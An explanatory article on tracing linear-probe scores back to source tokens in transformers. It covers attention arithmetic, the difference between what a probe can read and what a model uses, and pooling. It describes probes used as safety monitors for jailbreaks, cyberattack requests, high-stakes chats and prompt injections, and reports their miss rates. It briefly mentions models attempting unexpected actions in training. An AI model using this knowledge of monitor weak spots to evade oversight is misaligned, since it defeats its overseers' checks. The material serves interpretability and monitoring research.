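# Tracing a probe's output back to source tokens during text generation

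## Hidden states, attention and probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as toxicity, deception or the relation between two people in a sentence. Researchers began training probes in the mid-2010s to find out what information neural networks carry, and AI companies now use them to monitor models that the public uses, with little extra compute. A high toxicity score alone does not identify which words of the prompt, or of the reply so far, led to it. Several methods can find those words, and all of them depend on how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, moves information from one word to another.

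### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all models that write text are decoder-only transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a probability for every token that could come next. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) gives an example that is useful for following a single token. A model has to fill in the blanks of a sentence about a film actor's family. So far it has written "She is the wife of Bollywood actor, Jackie Shroff and mother of", and the right continuation is "Tiger", from the son's name, Tiger Shroff.

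The last token is "of". The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector of *d* learned numbers, in a table. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, *d* is 8,192. Every "of" starts from the same embedding, so at this point the vector holds no information about mothers or actors.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which all later components add their output. The model consists of a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.3-70B), and each layer adds to the stream twice, once from attention and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

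$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}_t^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{a}_t^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}_t^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position *t* after layer *l*, $\mathbf{a}$ is the attention output and $\mathbf{m}$ is the MLP output. A normalisation step rescales the stream before it enters each of the two blocks. Llama models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiply by learned gains. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, which makes it harder to treat the contributions separately. The MLP is also nonlinear, but it works on one position at a time.

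Attention is the only component that carries information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and every head *h* has its own learned matrices, which turn the normalised stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. (Bold **h** stands for a hidden state throughout, plain *h* for the number of a head.) To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at each source position *j* up to and including *t*, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

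$$\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. If three positions have scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, which brings word order into the calculation.

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, and its slice of the output projection, $W_{O,h}$, maps the average back to *d* numbers that go into the residual stream. In the notation of Popovič and Färber, head *h* contributes

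$$\Delta_{\mathrm{att},h}(t) = W_{O,h}\Big(\sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)\Big)$$

to position *t*, where $V_h(j)$ is the value vector at source position *j*. This is a sum with one term per source position, so one can take it apart by token.

After a few layers the vector at the last "of" is no longer generic. Earlier studies that Popovič and Färber review suggest roughly how this happens. Information about the subject collects at the last token of the subject's name, here "Shroff". Attention heads carry information about the relation ("mother of") to the position just before the answer, and attention then brings in the answer from several earlier positions. By then the vector at "Shroff" has taken in information from the words before it, so a head reading from that position fetches more than the word "Shroff".

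After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software around the model picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and the procedure starts again for the new token.

### Earlier words only, and the cache

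The sum in the softmax stops at *t*, so no position receives anything from later positions. The hidden state at the last "of" therefore cannot contain the word "Tiger" unless the model has already inferred it or it appeared earlier in the prompt. This is why Popovič and Färber use a fill-in-the-blanks task. In running text, the words that reveal a relation often come after the second name, so the hidden state just before that name cannot reflect them. Their prompt first shows the model the complete sentence with the names blanked out, and the model then writes it again with the names filled in.

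Since later tokens cannot change earlier positions, the keys and values of a finished position stay fixed as the text grows. Serving software stores them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model calculates queries, keys and values at one position, compares the queries with the stored keys and averages the stored values. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for every token. The cache holds only what is needed to continue generating, so attention weights and residual streams from earlier steps are lost unless someone saves them.

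### The linear probe

A probe taps into this process at some layer *l* and some position *t*, its reading position. The usual probe is linear:

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

The vector **w** has as many entries as the hidden state **h**, *b* is a constant, and *s* is the probe score. In an example with three dimensions instead of 8,192, where **w** = (2, −1, 0.5), **h** = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts this score into a probability of about 0.73. Attribution uses *s* because it is a plain sum, whereas the probability is not. A probe for several classes has a weight vector and a constant for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Many monitors combine scores or states from all positions, for example by taking their average or maximum.

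To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the language model over them and saves the hidden states. An optimiser then adjusts **w** and *b* to lower the cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for each example, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The language model does not change. Researchers choose the layer by testing. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of 80. Researchers also have to set a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. For their probes on Google's Gemini models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

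Accuracy is the simplest measure of success, but monitoring papers more often report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the threshold allows few false alarms. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reach a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless cases, the best probe catches 43% of the positive cases. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison catches 55%.

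### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe's strong performance is weaker evidence about the language model than it seems, and researchers worked this out well before probes became safety tools.

A probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity. It was 26.0 points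 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, although the two did almost equally well on real tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the control probes is therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperform it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

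A selective probe shows that the information is in the hidden state in an accessible form. A failed linear probe shows little, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, since the information may be there in a form that a linear function can't extract. Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, attributes this to the fact that the researcher trains the probe after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's training. It cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property even though it had the same value in every example the model was trained on, and so was useless for the model's task.

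The direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to change the hidden state and watch the output. Elazar and colleagues (whose experiment Belinkov also describes) trained a linear probe for a property, projected the probe's direction out of the representation, and repeated this until little of the property remained. High probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss in the model's performance after the removal. But in 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe's gradients to adjust hidden states, and their model got better at subject-verb agreement. So some probes do find information that the model uses, but one has to check each case.

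What a probe can decode from a token and how much that token affects the output can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes can recover the count from object tokens that no longer affect the answer. In middle layers, replacing object tokens flips the answer, although probes recover little about the count from them.

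Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied one truth probe at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. They described the hidden state with sparse features (learned directions of which few are active at once) and ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weight vector and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relies on and 1% for random features. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The order of the three groups seems solid for this probe, but the size of the differences is much less certain.

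The tokens that influence a probe's score may therefore differ from those that influence the model's next word. Popovič and Färber say that their own method explains the probe's decision but not the model's internal computation.

### Probes as monitors

A monitor only has to detect, so it can be useful without settling any of this. McKenzie and colleagues use probes to look for high-stakes interactions, conversations in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. Kramár and colleagues look for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put probes based on this work into the user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe on Claude's activations against jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. The probe gives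 a score at every token while Claude is still replying. OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own models, ahead of reviewer models that examine reasoning and tool use, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Probes are attractive because they need far less computation than the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter monitor takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per token, and an 8-billion-parameter one about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Their probe takes 2 × 8,192, or about 16,000, which is about a million times fewer than the smaller monitor, whose detection performance is in the same range. The estimate leaves out the computation of the hidden states, which is fair as long as the monitored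 model has to compute them anyway to answer.

Companies rarely rely on the probe alone. They use it to screen everything and send the doubtful cases to a more expensive model. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error of 2.64% for their chosen probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending about 8% of the cases to Flash brought the error below that of either alone, though the error bars are wide. Cunningham and colleagues report that their full system, with a probe as the first stage, costs 40 times less than running a separate classifier model over every exchange, and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

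*Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that in all models above 410 million parameters, the model's own output confidence detects hallucinations at least as well as a probe. A probe is therefore useful for this task mainly when a warning has to come before the first word of the answer.

When a monitor fires, a reviewer will want to know why. McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe on a harmless message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but the classification changed to low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency". Here "emergency" is a source token, which is a token in the prompt or the text generated so far from which information reached the reading position. An attribution gives each source token a number for how far it supports the score (positive)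 or opposes it (negative), and "emergency" should get a large positive number in this message. The researchers could guess which word was responsible because the message was two sentences long, but the harmless long prompts on which Kramár and colleagues tested their probes averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

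## Why a probe score does not show which tokens it rests on

Papers on probes often include heat maps, made by applying the probe at every position and colouring each token by its score. A heat map shows at which positions the probe can read the property, but not which tokens produced the score. Attention has already moved information between positions before the probe reads it, so a token may be bright because of a word several lines earlier.

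### How far information moves from its words

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction in the hidden states of small language models that separates positive from negative words. In the sentence "Don't doubt it", the score along this direction at "doubt" is negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and turns positive a few layers later, once the model has taken the negation into account. With a linear probe, the score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in all 27 negated examples they tried. A heat map of layer 10 would mark "doubt" as a positive word without showing that its score depends on "Don't".

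Models also store sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as punctuation. The researchers gave Pythia-2.8B, an open model, short stories in which two people love or hate parties and receive an invitation to a gala. They measured the gap between the logits of "excited" and "nervous" as the next word for one of the people, then replaced the value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preference. Replacing them throughout a phrase like "John hates parties," reduced the gap by 75%, compared with 38% for the words alone and 37% for the commas alone. Punctuation mattered more in longer texts. When the phrase ended in a period and the story continued immediately, the period had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase, but with 22 irrelevant tokens in between it had 1.15 times the effect.

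These stories are artificial, but the effect also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews with at least one comma that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of that loss, lowering accuracy to 82%, although the commas didn't always end an emotional phrase. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may miss part of how models represent sentiment. If so, these experiments leave some of the movement unmeasured.

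In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of a word remains at its own position in BERT, an older 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. They calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to small changes in each input token's embedding and scaled the results to add up to 100%. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of positions depended more on some other token than on their own. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token less than 2%. A share of 10.7% is therefore still large, but most of the state comes from other tokens. They criticise earlier probing studies for testing word-level properties without considering how much of the word was still there.

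At some positions, even the token's identity seems to disappear from the hidden state. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at the same position, one of the three before it, or the one after it. At most positions, the probes could still recover the current and previous tokens after the early layers. But their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars" or of a word that the model splits into several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. The researchers suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name at its last token.

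This seems to conflict with a result from Brunner and colleagues, who could match 93% of BERT's final hidden states to the right input token with a linear map. But their method only had to pick the right token from the same sentence, whereas the probes of Feucht and colleagues had to pick it from a vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000. The 93% is also an average over all positions, while erasure happens at particular ones. The erasure result itself covers only two Llama models and names the models have learned, and a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is gone. Still, for attribution, one can't rely on identifying a state's source tokens from the state alone. For example, a probe at "Wars" may get a strong signal that depends on "Star" even when the state has no readable trace of "Star".

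Probes that read only one position usually read the last token of the prompt, because that position has access to the entire prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that no other prompt position does, and that the state at the last token does not yet reflect anything the model has written. The token itself may be a question mark or a piece of formatting. A property can also be readable at more than one position. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes predict how a model represents a person's conduct, for instance whether the person acted voluntarily. Their balanced accuracy averages 73.8% at the last prompt token and 71.1% at the much later step where the model writes its verdict. The evidence in the story need not be at either position.

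### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a probe for negative mood reads the last token of "John hates parties, so he feels" and the model then writes "nervous". The question "Which tokens are behind this?" can mean four things, each with its own answer. The numbers in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern Tigges and colleagues found.

| | John | hates | parties | , | so | he | feels |
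|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score at this position | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Direct contribution to the score at the last position | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Replacement token | Mary | loves | rain | – | and | John | stays |
| Drop in the score at the last position after the replacement | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Drop in the logit of "nervous" after the replacement | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

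The probe scores in the first row are the heat map. They are high at "hates", at the comma and at "feels", so the probe can read the mood at all three tokens. They do not show that the score of 2.0 at "feels" came from the other two.

A direct contribution is what one position adds through attention to the state that the probe reads, with the attention weights held fixed. Here the comma has the largest direct contribution and "hates" has a much smaller one, because the information first went from "hates" to the comma and then from the comma to "feels". The contributions add up to 1.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from the MLPs, the embedding of "feels" and the probe's constant. Popovič and Färber's TokenScore method calculates numbers of this kind.

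A token's total effect is how much the score changes when someone replaces or removes the token and runs the model again. Replacing "hates" with "loves" reverses the mood, so the score drops by 3.5, from 2.0 to −1.5. Replacing the comma with a dash hardly changes the score, because the model can collect the same information at the dash. To keep the model from compensating in a similar way in their experiment, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights while changing the commas. Otherwise, the model could have stopped attending to the commas and read the words directly.

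The model's next word can depend on different tokens than the probe score does. If John hates rain instead of parties, his mood is still bad and the probe score barely changes, but "nervous" becomes an odd next word and "gloomy" fits better. The next word also depends on "feels", which calls for an adjective. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tests whether the probe score and the next word depend on separate features inside the model by removing the features behind one and checking whether the other is preserved.

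The right question depends on the purpose. A reviewer who suspects a false alarm needs the total effect, such as whether the probe would still have fired without the word "emergency". Someone checking whether a probe reads mostly from punctuation needs the direct contributions. Explaining why the model wrote a harmful sentence requires attributing the model's own output rather than the probe score.

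### Dividing a score over reading positions

Combining the scores from all positions, as many monitors do, is called pooling. It adds a second kind of number that looks like an attribution. Let $s_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + b$ be the probe score at position *t* in a text of *T* tokens. The common ways of pooling are all weighted sums:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, s_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t = 1$$

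They differ in the weights $\alpha_t$. The table uses McKenzie and colleagues' definitions, with a constant added, and shows the result for a text with three positions that score 4, 1 and −2.

| Pooling | Weight at position *t* | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/T$ | 1.0 |
| Max | 1 at the highest score, 0 elsewhere | 4.0 |
| Last token | 1 at position *T*, 0 elsewhere | −2.0 |
| Softmax | $\exp(s_t/\varphi)\,/\sum_i \exp(s_i/\varphi)$ | 2.1 with $\varphi = 5$ |
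| Attention | $\exp(\theta_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_t)\,/\sum_i \exp(\theta_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)$ | −0.8 if the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 |

The temperature $\varphi$ makes softmax pooling behave like the maximum when it is very small and like the mean when it is very large. An attention probe learns two vectors. The vector $\theta_q$ determines each position's weight, and the value vector $\theta_v$, which replaces **w**, determines its score. McKenzie and colleagues plot the weights and scores separately for some prompts, which helps diagnose the probe. In a prompt about a jammer, which the probe classifies as low-stakes, the dangerous word "jammer" gets a high score but little weight, while most of the weight goes to "research" and "purposes".

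In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and using only the last token did consistently badly. They suspect that judging stakes requires context from the whole conversation, which only the first three methods take into account. This can't be the whole explanation, because the state at the last token can also carry information from every earlier token, though it may not keep all of it in a form that a linear probe can use. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that the ranking depends on the data. In its tests on two small Gemma models, mean probes did better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

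For every method in the table, the terms $\alpha_t s_t$ add up exactly to the pooled score, so each position's share (for example, 40% from position 12) can be calculated without approximation. Some newer probes lack this property. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which predicts whether a reasoning model has settled on an answer, pools the last tokens of the most recent sentences and then applies a nonlinear function, so its score is not a sum over positions.

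But the exact division is over reading positions, and each hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ depends on all tokens up to *t*. The last-token probe assigns 100% of the score to the last position, whatever the text says. Mean pooling has the same problem, but it is less obvious. In the sentence about John, the seven scores in the first row average 1.44, and the position of "hates" supplies 2.6/7, or 0.37, about a quarter. Now suppose that replacing "hates" with "loves" pushes the score below zero there and at every later position. Each of these six scores falls by more than its full value, so the mean falls by more than 10.0/7, or 1.43. The total effect of "hates" is then more than 3.8 times its share in the division, because "hates" also affects the hidden states at the comma and the words after it.

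Sometimes an attention probe does put its weight on the tokens its information comes from. EleutherAI looked at the texts that most strongly activated its attention probes and found that a probe trained on short biographies puts its weight on gender-related words, which are probably the source of its information. However, the group calls such patterns only "sometimes illuminating". Its better-performing probes have eight heads, each with its own weights, and more heads generally spread the weight over more positions, which makes the patterns less informative.

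### Training a probe to mark the right tokens

One could train a probe to produce heat maps that are easier to interpret. The post *Try training token-level probes* reports a one-day attempt at this. The goal was to have a second language model question suspicious passages, but ordinary probe scores rose and fell throughout the text. Ordinary probes learn from one label per text, so the experiment instead labeled each token, with 1 for the words that make an answer false and 0 for everything else.

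Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated roughly 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A smaller Claude model then marked the false tokens, but it often skipped tokens or found nothing wrong. Removing these cases left token labels for about 100 answers. A logistic-regression probe was trained on the hidden states after layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. On held-out answers, it usually gave high scores only at the wrong word, whereas a probe trained on averaged hidden states gave diffuse scores. It also classified entire statements better than the averaging probe, although the two had different test sets.

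The evidence is thin, as the author says. The displayed examples are lightly cherry-picked, and the author also used the test set to choose the regularisation strength. The probe sometimes fired on numbers and performed poorly on multi-token names. The author attributes this to inconsistent labels, but some of the errors are unavoidable because the first token of a name is often not enough to identify it. The author also tried a few factual statements that were not answers to questions, and the results were mostly negative.

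Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They had five models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude 4 Sonnet to check these against the web. Every token of an unsupported entity got the label 1. For their two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, this gave about 25,000 training samples. A whole phrase can get the label 1 even if only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". So they gradually shifted the training objective from labelling every token to getting the highest score in each phrase right.

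On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90, while the best baseline based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.71. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the supported entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones and the LoRA version caught 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for deployment. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes do better than linear ones on the same kind of task. However, a nonlinear probe's score is harder to decompose.

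The labels limit what we can conclude from these numbers. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as hallucinated when Claude found too little information to decide. Some errors also have no token to label. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the person and the city both exist, and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues call such relational errors the core limitation of their approach.

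Token labels make heat maps more useful by putting the high score on the doubtful claim, where a reader can find it, but they don't reveal the source tokens behind that score. In the example from the post, the probe should give "London" a high score. If "France" were changed to "England", "London" would be correct and should get a low score. The score at "London" must therefore depend on "France" if the probe works. But the training label for "France" is 0, so the more closely the probe matches its labels, the less it highlights this evidence.

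In the same study, Obeso and colleagues also ran each model's probe on text that other models had written, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Much of what the probes detect is therefore available to any capable model that reads the answer, so a high score does not necessarily reflect how the writing model came to make the claim. Training a probe with LoRA adapters also changes the model's hidden states, so an attribution would describe the modified model rather than the original.

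### Context or memory

A second approach trains the probe to predict where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model took an answer from its prompt or from what it learned in training. They mention Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. An airline would like to know whether such an answer comes from its policy documents or from the model's training.

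To get labelled data, the researchers built AttriWiki, a procedure that leaves the model only one place to find the answer. It takes a Wikipedia passage, picks a named entity and asks the model about it without the passage, using three different prompts. If the model names the entity at least once, the entity counts as known. The procedure then deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to complete a sentence such as "The composer is called ..." from memory. If the model never names the entity, the mention stays in the passage and the model has to read it there. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The linear probe reads a weighted average of all layers, with weights learned in training, rather than one fixed layer.

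The linear probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the entity. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number for each class and averages the two classes, with 1 as a perfect score. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages got 0.65 to 0.68, so the data contain some verbal clues, but far too few to explain the probe's performance.

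Without retraining, accuracy was between 0.94 and nearly 1 on two other question sets. But all the answers in one set came from a passage and all those in the other came from memory, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage could have done equally well. The researchers therefore paired known facts with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. In a harder version, which used unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the correct answer word for word, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and to 0.541, close to guessing, for a small neural network. Boer and colleagues did not check that these paragraphs were irrelevant, so some of the apparent errors may be correct. Even so, the drop suggests that the probes partly rely on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

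Such a probe can be useful. When the model had to rely on memory but the probe indicated that it had used a misleading passage, errors were up to about 70% more frequent, and in the reverse case about 30% more frequent. But the probe outputs only a single number for a kind of source. If an airline's chatbot works from 40 pages of policy documents and the probe outputs "context", an employee still has to find the sentence. Boer and colleagues extract the hidden state at one token and train on one label per answer, and neither indicates where in the prompt the information was.

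An answer can depend on source tokens even when the probe's output is "memory". When someone asks "Who developed general relativity?" without supplying a text, the name Einstein comes from the model's weights, but the words "general relativity" determine which name the model retrieves. Replacing them with "the theory of evolution" changes the answer to Darwin, while the probe's output should be "memory" in both cases.

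## Splitting the score over the tokens that attention reads

An attention head's output is a sum with one term per source position, and a linear function of a sum equals the sum of the function applied to each term. The score of a linear probe that reads the output of attention heads therefore splits exactly over the positions those heads attend to. The direct contributions in the example about John follow from this split.

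### From a head's output to token contributions

Take a linear probe with weight vector **w** and constant *b* that reads what head *h* adds at position *t*. Putting the formula for the head's output into the formula for the probe gives

$$s = b + \mathbf{w}\cdot W_{O,h}\Big(\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)\Big) = b + \sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,u_h(j)$$

where $u_h(j) = \mathbf{w}\cdot W_{O,h}V_h(j)$ is the value score of position *j*. It is the amount the head would add to the probe score if it gave *j* all of its attention. Multiplying it by the actual attention weight gives the direct contribution of *j*.

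Suppose a probe for the relation "crosses", which holds between a bridge and a river, reads a head that attends to three tokens. The numbers are invented, and the constant is zero.

| | bridge | crosses | river | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Value score | 1 | 4 | −1 | |
| Direct contribution | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.9 |

"River" gets more attention than "bridge", but it lowers the class's score. That could happen if the training data also mentioned rivers in many sentences about towns on their banks. A heat map of the attention weights would rank "river" second without showing that its contribution is negative.

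Attention weights also leave out the length of the value vectors they multiply. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20. The result has length 2, twice what a weight of 1 on a value vector of length 1 would produce.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector. But a length is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that raise the score from tokens that lower it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes the same limitation in a method called IFR, whose token scores are never negative and don't depend on the output being explained. The dot product with **w** can be negative, and it depends on the particular score being explained.

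When there are several attention heads, a token's contributions are summed over all of them. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel in this sum, so a token that contributes 2.0 through one head and −1.9 through another ends up at 0.1. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports similar opposition between whole heads in a classifier that separates prompt injections (text meant to slip instructions into a model) from benign text. A few heads dominate, and some push the output toward the injection class while others push it toward the benign class.

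The arithmetic takes little compute. One can multiply **w** by the transpose of $W_{O,h}$ once per head, which gives a vector the same length as the head's value vectors (128 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B), and then take its dot product with each value vector in the cache. The attention weights are harder to get, because serving software normally discards them.

### Output logits and sparse features

The same split works for any quantity that is linear in a head's output, and researchers first used it for the model's own next-word logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) divides a logit into one term per source position and layer, plus terms for the MLPs and the embedding.

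In the same year, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used the split to study how models recall facts. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output adds to the logit of a chosen word. They extended it from whole heads to single source tokens. In the notation used so far, head *h* adds

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(j,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\;\mathbf{o}_y\cdot W_{O,h}V_h(j)}{\sigma_t}$$

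to the logit of word *y* from position *j*. Here $\mathbf{o}_y$ is the column for *y* in the model's final matrix, and $\sigma_t$ is the factor by which the last normalisation divides the state. The column $\mathbf{o}_y$ has the role that **w** has for a probe.

They ran 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly on Pythia-2.8B. Some heads draw almost all of their contribution from the subject's name and raise the scores of facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks for. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both. In these mixed heads, the total for "Italy" combines contributions from "Colosseum" and "country", which only the split by source token can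 separate. The researchers assigned a head to the subject or the relation if the two contributions differed tenfold, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the split to sparse features. They trained a small network to describe a layer's attention output with such features. Before the threshold function that sets negative values to zero, the activation of feature *i* is

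$$f_i^{\mathrm{pre}} = \sum_h \mathbf{w}_{i,h}\cdot\mathbf{z}_h(t), \qquad \mathbf{z}_h(t) = \sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

if one leaves out constants. This is the formula of a linear probe on attention output, except that the direction comes from unlabelled text. Kissane and colleagues call the result direct feature attribution, and they calculate it by head or by source position.

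One of their features in GPT-2 small is active at words that have already occurred next to "and" or "or". In one text it is active at the name "Flores", and the largest contribution to that activation comes from an earlier "Flores" in the phrase "and Flores drove to". The activation alone shows only that the feature responds to the second "Flores", while the attribution also locates the first, which helped the researchers work out what the feature detects.

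### HeadScore and TokenScore

Popovič and Färber brought the method to trained probes. Their probe does not read the residual stream. Its inputs are single entries of what individual heads add at the reading position:

$$x_m = \big[\Delta_{\mathrm{att},h_m}(t)\big]_{d_m}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_{m=1}^{M}W_{c,m}\,x_m$$

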